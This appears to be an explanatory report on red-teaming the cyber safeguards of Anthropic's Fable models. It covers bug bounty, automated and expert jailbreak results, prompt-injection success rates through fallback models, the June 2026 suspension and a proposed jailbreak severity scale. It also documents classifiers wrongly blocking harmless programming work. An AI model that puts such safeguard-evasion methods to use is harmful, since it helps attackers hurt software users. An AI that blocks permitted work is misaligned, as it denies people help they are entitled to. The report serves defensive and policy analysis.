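Anthropic and OpenAI took similar approaches to data storage at almost the same time. The Stack reported in August that an Anthropic employee had confirmed the company's plan for customer-held monitoring one day after OpenAI described similar technology. Both companies want to monitor use over time, but many of their largest customers would not hand over the records.

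## How well the blocks hold up under testing

Developers do not see the attackers their safeguards miss, so they invite or pay people to attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. They use the results to estimate how well the safeguards would work against criminals.

A safeguard that blocks every openly worded request for ransomware may still fail against an expert within an afternoon, so a test has to include skilled attackers as well as ordinary requests. When an expert gets through, the tester should record how long it took and whether the same approach works on one task or on hundreds. The model must also be able to do the tasks without safeguards, because otherwise a failed attack may only show that the model lacks the skill. Anthropic chose tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware, that models at the level of its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete.

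### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request is in the safety margin or only ambiguously harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behavior, such as writing an exploit for a particular program. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

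Breadth matters because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak. If a jailbreak costs *C* to develop and works in *n* attacks, each attack has to earn back only

*C* / *n*.

Suppose that developing a jailbreak costs $50,000 (*C*), an invented figure. A jailbreak that works against only one target is worth developing only if that target is rich. If it works against 1,000 targets, the cost is $50 per target, which a criminal could recover from very small businesses.

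These categories leave out how long a jailbreak keeps working within one task. Some jailbreaks get a model to answer a single question, while others keep it helping through every step of a break-in. A jailbreak can work on many kinds of requests and still be little use for a complete attack.

### Requests with little or no evasion

Open requests for harmful help are the easiest test for the blocks to pass. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking evaluations with blocking switched on, but nobody was trying to get around the blocks. The model's own refusals are weaker. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the outer safeguards, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so its outer safeguards have to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

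An outside partner sent Fable 5 single messages asking for help with planning attacks, writing exploits or evading detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested. So in June an amateur who copied a jailbreak from the internet would probably have failed. The test did not cover new jailbreaks or long conversations, and Anthropic does not name the partner or report how many requests it sent.

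### A thousand hours of bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the failures they find. Anthropic ran one with Gray Swan, a company that organizes attacks on AI models. By June 5, participants in the public competition had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak. Two attacks each succeeded on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones with plausible defensive uses.

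The public competition used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, although Anthropic's launch announcement presented the thousand hours as evidence about Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5, and a probe that Anthropic had trained on the same data as Fable 5's probe but on Opus 4.8's activations. Participants attacked Fable 5 itself only in a smaller, private competition. They made 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic admits that its checks on participants and the short duration kept the number of submissions low.

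A result of zero leaves more room for failure than it seems to. If nothing happens in *N* independent attempts, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about

3 / *N*,

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For the 2,000 submissions on Fable 5, that is 0.15%. At that rate, another 2,000 submissions would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent either, because attackers learn from their failures.

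The hours are also weaker evidence than the same amount of testing by specialists would be. A hundred attempts an hour is one every 36 seconds, so many were probably quick. Participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

### Four hundred turns of automated attack

Anthropic's internal test covers some of what the bounty left out. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals tries to get another model to complete a short hacking task. The attacking model has up to 400 turns and can start again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks against the public Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards. It completed 5% against Fable 5.

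Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because the tasks are mostly simple and some have innocent uses. One of the simplest is encrypting files on a remote server. At launch, the company had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. That is plausible, since a longer attack gives the classifiers more chances to detect it. But the test uses only one kind of attacker and may miss approaches a person would think of.

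### Experts with several days

The UK's AISI attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards with methods of its own choosing, combining manual and automated jailbreaking with the work of cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about offensive cybersecurity, including some about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack in a row. By launch, it could not reliably get the model to carry out a complete long attack, but it was working on changes that might make this possible.

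AISI called these results interim. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it warned against using the hours and days its attacks took to compare Fable 5 with other models. This is still the most informative of the June tests, because skilled people attacked the real product. It also makes the unnamed partner's perfect score less reassuring, since AISI needed only hours to get answers to single questions.

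Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Fable 5 met this standard if only a complete attack counts as a failure, but not if answering offensive cybersecurity questions also counts.

Three weeks after launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that it considered the jailbreaks reported so far minor. The second claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, unless the answers about exploitation had little practical use. AISI did not rate their usefulness in its statement.

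Anthropic also hired private companies to attack the safeguards. Most of the June work again used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in. The table compares the companies' June results with the September results for Fable 5.1.

| Tester | Results for Fable 5's safeguards, June | Results for Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Exploited one Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
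| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task, without success | Over 6,700 prompts; no output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| ALICE | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests; completed none of the tasks | Not among the testers listed |
| Gray Swan | The bug bounty | An automated attacker got useful answers to 2 of 200 questions and no working exploit in 24 scenarios |

The Firefox exploit is the clearest narrow harmful jailbreak in these tests. Trajectory Labs had developed it against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The company then spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak, and got some answers to single questions but made limited progress on longer tasks.

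In September, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that the model had given only help that its policy allows. Four of the sessions ended with a working exploit, but Anthropic attributes the critical steps to a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that such a model could have done about as well without Fable, though it reports no trial in which the weaker model worked alone.

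### Later models and government testers

Anthropic revised its automated test for Fable 5.1, changing some tasks and running it eight times on each model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Because the new model is better at hacking, an attacker who gets past the blocks gains more than before.

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either model, whereas in June it had reported no universal jailbreak. The new rating also takes into account how easily attackers could find and use a jailbreak, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not be rated critical.

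Government testers have published little about these safeguards beyond AISI's interim statement. According to Anthropic, researchers at AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures and does not describe the test design. In its section on attacks against Fable 5.1's safeguards, it names only private companies as testers. In June it promised designated government partners early access to new safeguards, so officials may have tested Fable 5.1 without publishing the results.

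Fable 5.2 followed in November. Early tests showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both can be true if the classifiers have become better at recognizing harmless work. The best evidence of robustness would come from having the same experts attack both versions for the same length of time.

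*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent comparison by the research organization FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while an attacker could reliably get help from Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. The comparison dates from July, before OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

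FAR.AI concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. For cyberattacks this is partly right, because an attacker will choose the cheapest model that can carry out the attack. But jailbreaking a model with weaker hacking skills gives the attacker less help, so strong safeguards still matter most on the most capable models.

### When the weaker model answers

The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break of Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's September tests ran on the fallback model, usually Opus 4.8, but this is true of only some of the tests.

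The tests also measured the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This differs from a jailbreak because the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The table gives Anthropic's results without the extra probes the company uses against prompt injection.

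| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attacks | How many ran on a fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% of attempts | All |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% of attempts | All |
| Browsing the web | 29 of 1,100 | 21 |
| Operating a computer | 2 of 2,800 | 1 |
| Gray Swan's benchmark of mixed tasks | 5 of 7,124 | 1 |

The summary holds for the coding tests but not for the others. On Gray Swan's benchmark, fallback made almost no difference: attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time on the fallback model and 0.07% on Fable 5.1. In the browser test, about 16% of attempts went to a fallback model. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of those attempts and under 1% of the rest.

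The coding results do not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8. The classifiers routed the attempts that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 may have received the easier ones. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests from the stronger attacker without a failure, which is encouraging, but a fair comparison would give both models the same attacks.

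These results still show a weakness in the design. Opus 4.8 is worse at writing exploits, which reduces the danger from malicious users, but it is not necessarily good at resisting hidden instructions. A programmer whose harmless work triggers the classifier may therefore get a model that an outsider can manipulate more easily.

Replacing Opus 4.8 with a newer model would not necessarily help. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 19.47% against the smaller Sonnet 5. The extra probes helped more, cutting the rate for Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, no attack succeeded with Anthropic's full set of protections turned on. Software that keeps the API's default settings avoids the problem, because under those settings no other model answers a flagged request.

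Fallback can also help attackers, because Opus models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused by itself. As a result, Fable 5.1 with fallback did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone in Anthropic's tests of general behavior. Anthropic notes that the Opus models' answers may not help an attacker as much.

### Slow, costly and detectable

Anthropic doubts that it can rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before attackers use them at scale. The relevant measure is therefore how much harm attackers do with a jailbreak before it stops working.

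Suppose an attacker starts using a working jailbreak on day 0. Anthropic notices after *a* days and needs another *b* days to block it, while the attacker needs *s* days to expand from one victim to many. Anthropic meets its aim if

*a* + *b* < *s*.

The red-team tests measure how long an attacker needs to reach day 0. That time helps Anthropic only if the failed attempts reveal the attacker. Each block leaves a signal, so an account that triggers hundreds of blocks should stand out, and Anthropic could close it before the attacker succeeds. If nobody notices the attempts, an attacker who needs five days to succeed is delayed only by that long.

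Anthropic took two weeks to repair the gap reported in June, which gives a rough idea of *b*. Both models were offline during the repair, so nobody could use the gap. If Fable had stayed online, two weeks might have been enough for a criminal group to attack many victims. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

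Whether the cost of a jailbreak deters an attacker depends on the attacker's other options. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, so a criminal has reason to pay for a jailbreak of Fable 5.2 only for work that Kimi cannot do. As free models improve, the same cost deters more attackers, but the work that still requires a jailbreak is also the most dangerous.

A blind test could give better evidence on detection. Anthropic could hire experts to attack Fable through ordinary paid accounts without telling the staff who watch for misuse, and record whether those staff noticed before the experts completed an attack. Invited testers presumably do not lose their accounts after repeated blocks, so the published results may understate how hard a real attack would be. The test should also include businesses with zero data retention, because Anthropic has fewer records there to help it detect misuse.

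Figures from real use would be even more convincing. Anthropic could publish how long each serious jailbreak had worked before it was discovered, how many accounts had used it and who noticed it first. Prices on criminal markets would provide a check that does not depend on the company. If jailbreaks of Fable were expensive there and buyers complained that they soon stopped working, that would support Anthropic's claim. If victims or police traced attacks to Fable before Anthropic noticed them, Anthropic's detection would be too slow, no matter how many hours the red teams had spent without finding a universal jailbreak.

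## The June 2026 shutdown and how to rate a safeguard failure

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but developers and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious such a failure was. Anthropic proposed a way to do so when the model returned.

### From release to redeployment

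Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. Within days, US officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

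At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against a particular frontier AI model.

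Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A check at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order could also cover indirect use, such as when a company's internal software automatically passes a foreign employee's request to Fable. Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On June 14, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quoted Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director. She thought the order gave defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI.

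The government first eased the restrictions on June 26, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Poireault reported. The government lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Other Glasswing members, including the foreign ones, had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed widening access.

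### What the two sides disagreed about

The government has made little of its reasoning public, and its letter gave no details of the national security concern. CNAS says that the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access.

The concern is understandable, because Fable 5 has the same hacking skill as Mythos 5 and only the safeguards kept that skill from the public. An official with a credible report that someone had bypassed the safeguards could not know how much more the same technique would unlock.

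Anthropic replied that the findings gave attackers nothing new. On June 12 it said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By June 30 it had tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

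If these tests are right, an attacker could have found everything in the report by other means. The tests are weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that produced easy findings in a demonstration might also produce hard ones, even if weaker models can match the easy ones. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it published no results from harder targets.

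The exploit also weakens Anthropic's description of the case as borderline. The policy Anthropic published in July allows Fable to find flaws that other models can find, but blocks it from generating exploits automatically. Under that policy, the exploit code was a real failure of the block, though apparently a harmless one.

Anthropic had a stronger argument about consistency. It said that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. CNAS notes that AISI took only six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a model with hacking skills near those of Mythos Preview. The government did not use export controls against GPT-5.5.

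Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works for American and foreign criminals alike, so a rule based on nationality would have left American criminals with access while cutting off foreign defenders. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a jailbreak because they already had access without the cybersecurity blocks. Suspending only the public model until Anthropic repaired it would have addressed the reported failure while disrupting defenders much less. The Commerce Department may have used the fastest legal power it had.

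### The repair and its price

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, Fable may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also produces more false positives during routine programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

By Anthropic's own account, the fix was a bad trade on technical grounds. Anthropic describes the behavior it now blocks as routine defensive work that weaker models can do, so the fix hindered programmers but had almost no effect on attackers. Its main benefit was getting the model back online. The 99% figure also applies to only one known technique and does not predict how the classifier will handle new ones.

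According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the safeguards even before the repair. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so if Anthropic's account is right, the department's own specialists did not consider the original safeguards weak.

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two researchers who work on jailbreaks, call the new channel unusually open in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers, but the channel pays nothing. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks related to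 chemical and biological weapons still forbids participants to publish jailbreaks without its consent, even after they have been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted its proposed standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale's five levels run from CJS-0, for a finding that gives attackers nothing, through low, medium and high severity to CJS-4, for critical severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

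The rating starts from separate scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
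| Ease of weaponization | How much effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level exploits but works only for someone with rare prompting skill would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker has to know enough to pick out what works.

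Let *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* be the scores in the order of the table. The provisional level is

*T*(*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*) if *g* > 0, and CJS-0 if *g* = 0,

where *T* converts the total into a level.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by roughly the same factor *k*. The danger is then

*k*<sup>*g*</sup> × *k*<sup>*b*</sup> × *k*<sup>*w*</sup> × *k*<sup>*d*</sup> = *k*<sup>*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*</sup>,

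so a technique that is both powerful and widely known is much worse than one that is only powerful. Anthropic gives no value for *k* but calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". The special rule for *g* = 0 is necessary because a useless jailbreak that everyone knows would otherwise collect points on the other three axes.

Very different jailbreaks can get the same total. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A well-known jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly might score 1, 3, 3 and 3. Another that produces expert-level attacks but is hard to find and use might score 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both total 10, but a developer might reasonably respond to the first by rushing out a repair and to the second by looking for signs that a foreign intelligence service is using it.

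The provisional level is a floor. Whoever does the rating may raise the final level above it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three grounds for raising it, and allows others:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to repair the weakness soon.
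- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unrepaired ones.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with the example of a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell logging flaw, either in December 2021 or today. In the 2021 case, no other tool can find the flaw, so the capability gain is high.

The technique would still score 0 for breadth if it found only Log4Shell, and low on the last two axes if only one expert could make it work. The total could then understate the danger. The first ground for raising a level applies here because Log4Shell was at that time a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

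In the present-day case, the jailbreak adds no capability, so scoring stops at CJS-0. The jailbreak would get that rating even if the technique were public and worked on the first try.

If one accepts Anthropic's tests, the Amazon findings would also rate CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same results. An official who suspected the technique could unlock more would have scored the capability gain higher. The scale would have narrowed but not settled that disagreement in June, leaving one question that testers could investigate.

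A rating that depends on other tools needs to be updated regularly. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro probably lowered the rating that some jailbreaks deserve. A technique should be rated higher if it still works on the developer's next, stronger model.

### Who does the scoring

The floor rule prevents a company from arguing for a lower level after adding up the scores. But the company also chooses the scores, and a single zero for capability gain ends the process. That score is the hardest for outsiders to check, because they need access to the jailbreak, the model and a fair selection of rival tools.

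Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading their own failures. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They also want a company's leadership to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company to publish how often this happens. For the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, notify every affected developer and publish the results once the problem is fixed. Software security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so he has his own stake in outside testing, but he also has direct experience of companies disputing how severe a finding is.

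Four days before Anthropic outlined its proposal, CNAS recommended that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. CNAS's scale also has four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, records whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale covers depth only indirectly, by assuming that a broad technique is more likely to work at every step of an attack. That assumption can fail, so depth deserves its own score.

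Government scoring would keep the developers' commercial interest out of the ratings, but it would not remove every conflict of interest. If CAISI had rated the Amazon jailbreak in June, it would have been judging whether its own department had overreacted.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that CVSS rates how severe a flaw is in theory, without considering whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected system. Many organizations nevertheless used the score alone to decide what to repair first, and the US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on it. The article predicts that a jailbreak scale will have the same problem. For example, jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than jailbreaking an agent that can change a company's live systems.

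This objection matters most to businesses that build products on a model, and less to the question in June of what a malicious user could do with Fable. A malicious user can choose the setup, so a developer should assume that the user has given the model whatever tools it needs.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it applies to. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the developers would still have a say.

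In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria are close to Anthropic's first three axes. The proposal could bring in OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name as a partner, but the objection that developers are writing the rules for judging their own products still applies.

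### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

Ten days before the shutdown, the government had chosen a voluntary approach. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Its main provisions direct federal agencies to use more AI for defense, coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities, prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime and set up a voluntary framework for releasing frontier models securely (Mayer Brown, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*).

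Under that framework, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also included the secretary of commerce in the consultations. It provides for classified tests of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

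The June 12 directive showed that the government would use compulsion when it was worried enough. A lawyer quoted anonymously by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer for testing if the government might act drastically on results the developer considered wrong. Anthropic responded by offering more cooperation. When Fable returned, it made these commitments:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, chosen government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards and can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
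- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the new safeguards built in response.
- It will join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order created.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

OpenAI also cooperated by staging the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. So the shutdown did not end voluntary cooperation by these two companies, though it may have made refusing seem riskier. Early testing also depends on someone deciding that a model "materially" advances the frontier, and Anthropic's commitment does not specify who.

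Outsiders still cannot see what standard the government applies. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions would soon become useless. But the government could publish the criteria for delaying or withdrawing a model without revealing the tests. Without the criteria, a developer can't prepare for a decision and nobody else can tell whether the government treats companies equally.

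### Approval before release

In early December, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They describe this as "in effect formalizing" what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

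A license would replace informal pressure with a legal decision that a company could prepare for. But it would not have prevented the June dispute, because officials learned of the Amazon findings after the release. They would still have needed a way to judge a new jailbreak quickly and the power to order something less than a complete shutdown, such as a repair by a deadline.

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A company that lost two models overnight has an obvious reason to want limits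 on the government's power to block releases. Some limits would also benefit the public, since the June directive took a model away from vetted defenders without explanation. But a law that only restrained the government would let the company selling an unsafe model decide whether to release it.

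## What wrong blocks cost defenders

The fix that brought Claude Fable 5 back in July also made it block more harmless programming requests. In the Claude app, a weaker model answers the blocked requests, which may be only a nuisance. But a security team's ordinary work resembles an attack, so wrong blocks can make the model useless for part of the team's job.

### Why the average hides security staff

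At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Most people who use a general-purpose model never ask it about hacking, and their sessions dominate the average. If security staff account for a share *s* of sessions, and the classifiers interrupt a share *r*<sub>1</sub> of theirs and *r*<sub>2</sub> of everyone else's, the average is

*s* × *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*) × *r*<sub>2</sub>.

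Suppose, using invented figures, that *s* is 2%, *r*<sub>1</sub> is 60% and *r*<sub>2</sub> is 1%. The average is then 2.2%. The average would rise only to 3% even if the classifiers interrupted every session by a security professional.

The average also counts a session only once, however many times the classifiers interrupt it, and it includes correct blocks. It predates the July repair.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a more useful comparison. It sampled cybersecurity sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of these each newer model's safeguards would block. Defensive work includes writing secure code, patching known flaws and containing a break-in. Fable 5.1's safeguards would block far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

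This test covers the right people, but it probably understates their difficulties. The sample excludes defenders who had already given up on Claude, as well as authorized penetration tests, which don't count as purely defensive. The language model that graded the sessions may also misclassify the same borderline cases that the classifiers do.

### Five points on Terminal-Bench

Wrong blocks also affect people who do no security work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests AI agents on 66 programming and engineering tasks, which they carry out by typing commands. Many of the tasks are in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of its attempts and Fable 5.1 in 55.8%.

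The system card reports these scores without explaining the gap. Anthropic explains it in a footnote to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which paddo quotes: the gap "reflects the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

Anthropic itself attributes the loss to its cybersecurity classifiers, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to ten points. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored only about three points apart on the same benchmark (42% and 45%), even though Fable 5 blocked more harmless work.

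The word "earlier" in the footnote suggests that Anthropic improved the safeguards between the test and the release. If so, users of the released Fable 5.1 probably lost less than five points.

The gap allows a rough estimate of how often the classifiers intervened. If every blocked attempt counted as a failure and the blocked tasks were of average difficulty, the classifiers stopped about one in twelve attempts (5.1 / 60.9). If Opus 4.8 took over and completed some of the blocked tasks, the classifiers must have intervened more often. paddo argues that none of this work was related to security. The published list of subjects supports that, but it describes only the benchmark's emphasis, so a few of the 66 tasks could still involve security.

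Users had noticed something similar in July, when many complained that Fable 5 had come back less capable. According to paddo, the benchmarking group BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the model had not changed. The classifiers were passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The reductions in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic says it has since cut the number of blocks twice. The table shows its figures for Fable 5.1, relayed by paddo, and Fable 5.2, relayed by Pogorelec.

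| Models compared | What Anthropic counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | Wrong cybersecurity blocks | 60% |
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | Interventions per session in Claude Code | About 60% |
| Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 | All blocks | About 55% |
| Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity blocks | About 60% |
| Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 | Biology blocks | About 40% |

The Fable 5.2 figures come from early testing in the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). Blocks fell by 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for biology and 55% overall. If nearly all blocks concerned one of these two subjects, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 and about two thirds of those on Fable 5.2.

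Two successive 60% reductions would leave 16 cybersecurity blocks for every 100 at Fable 5's launch. This is only a rough guide, because the Fable 5.1 figure covers only mistaken blocks, while the Fable 5.2 figure covers all blocks.

That difference also matters for Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less. Pogorelec cites no test results for the claim. Another perfect score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples would rule out a large loss of protection against openly harmful requests, but it would be weak evidence of protection against skilled attackers.

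### Two cases and many complaints

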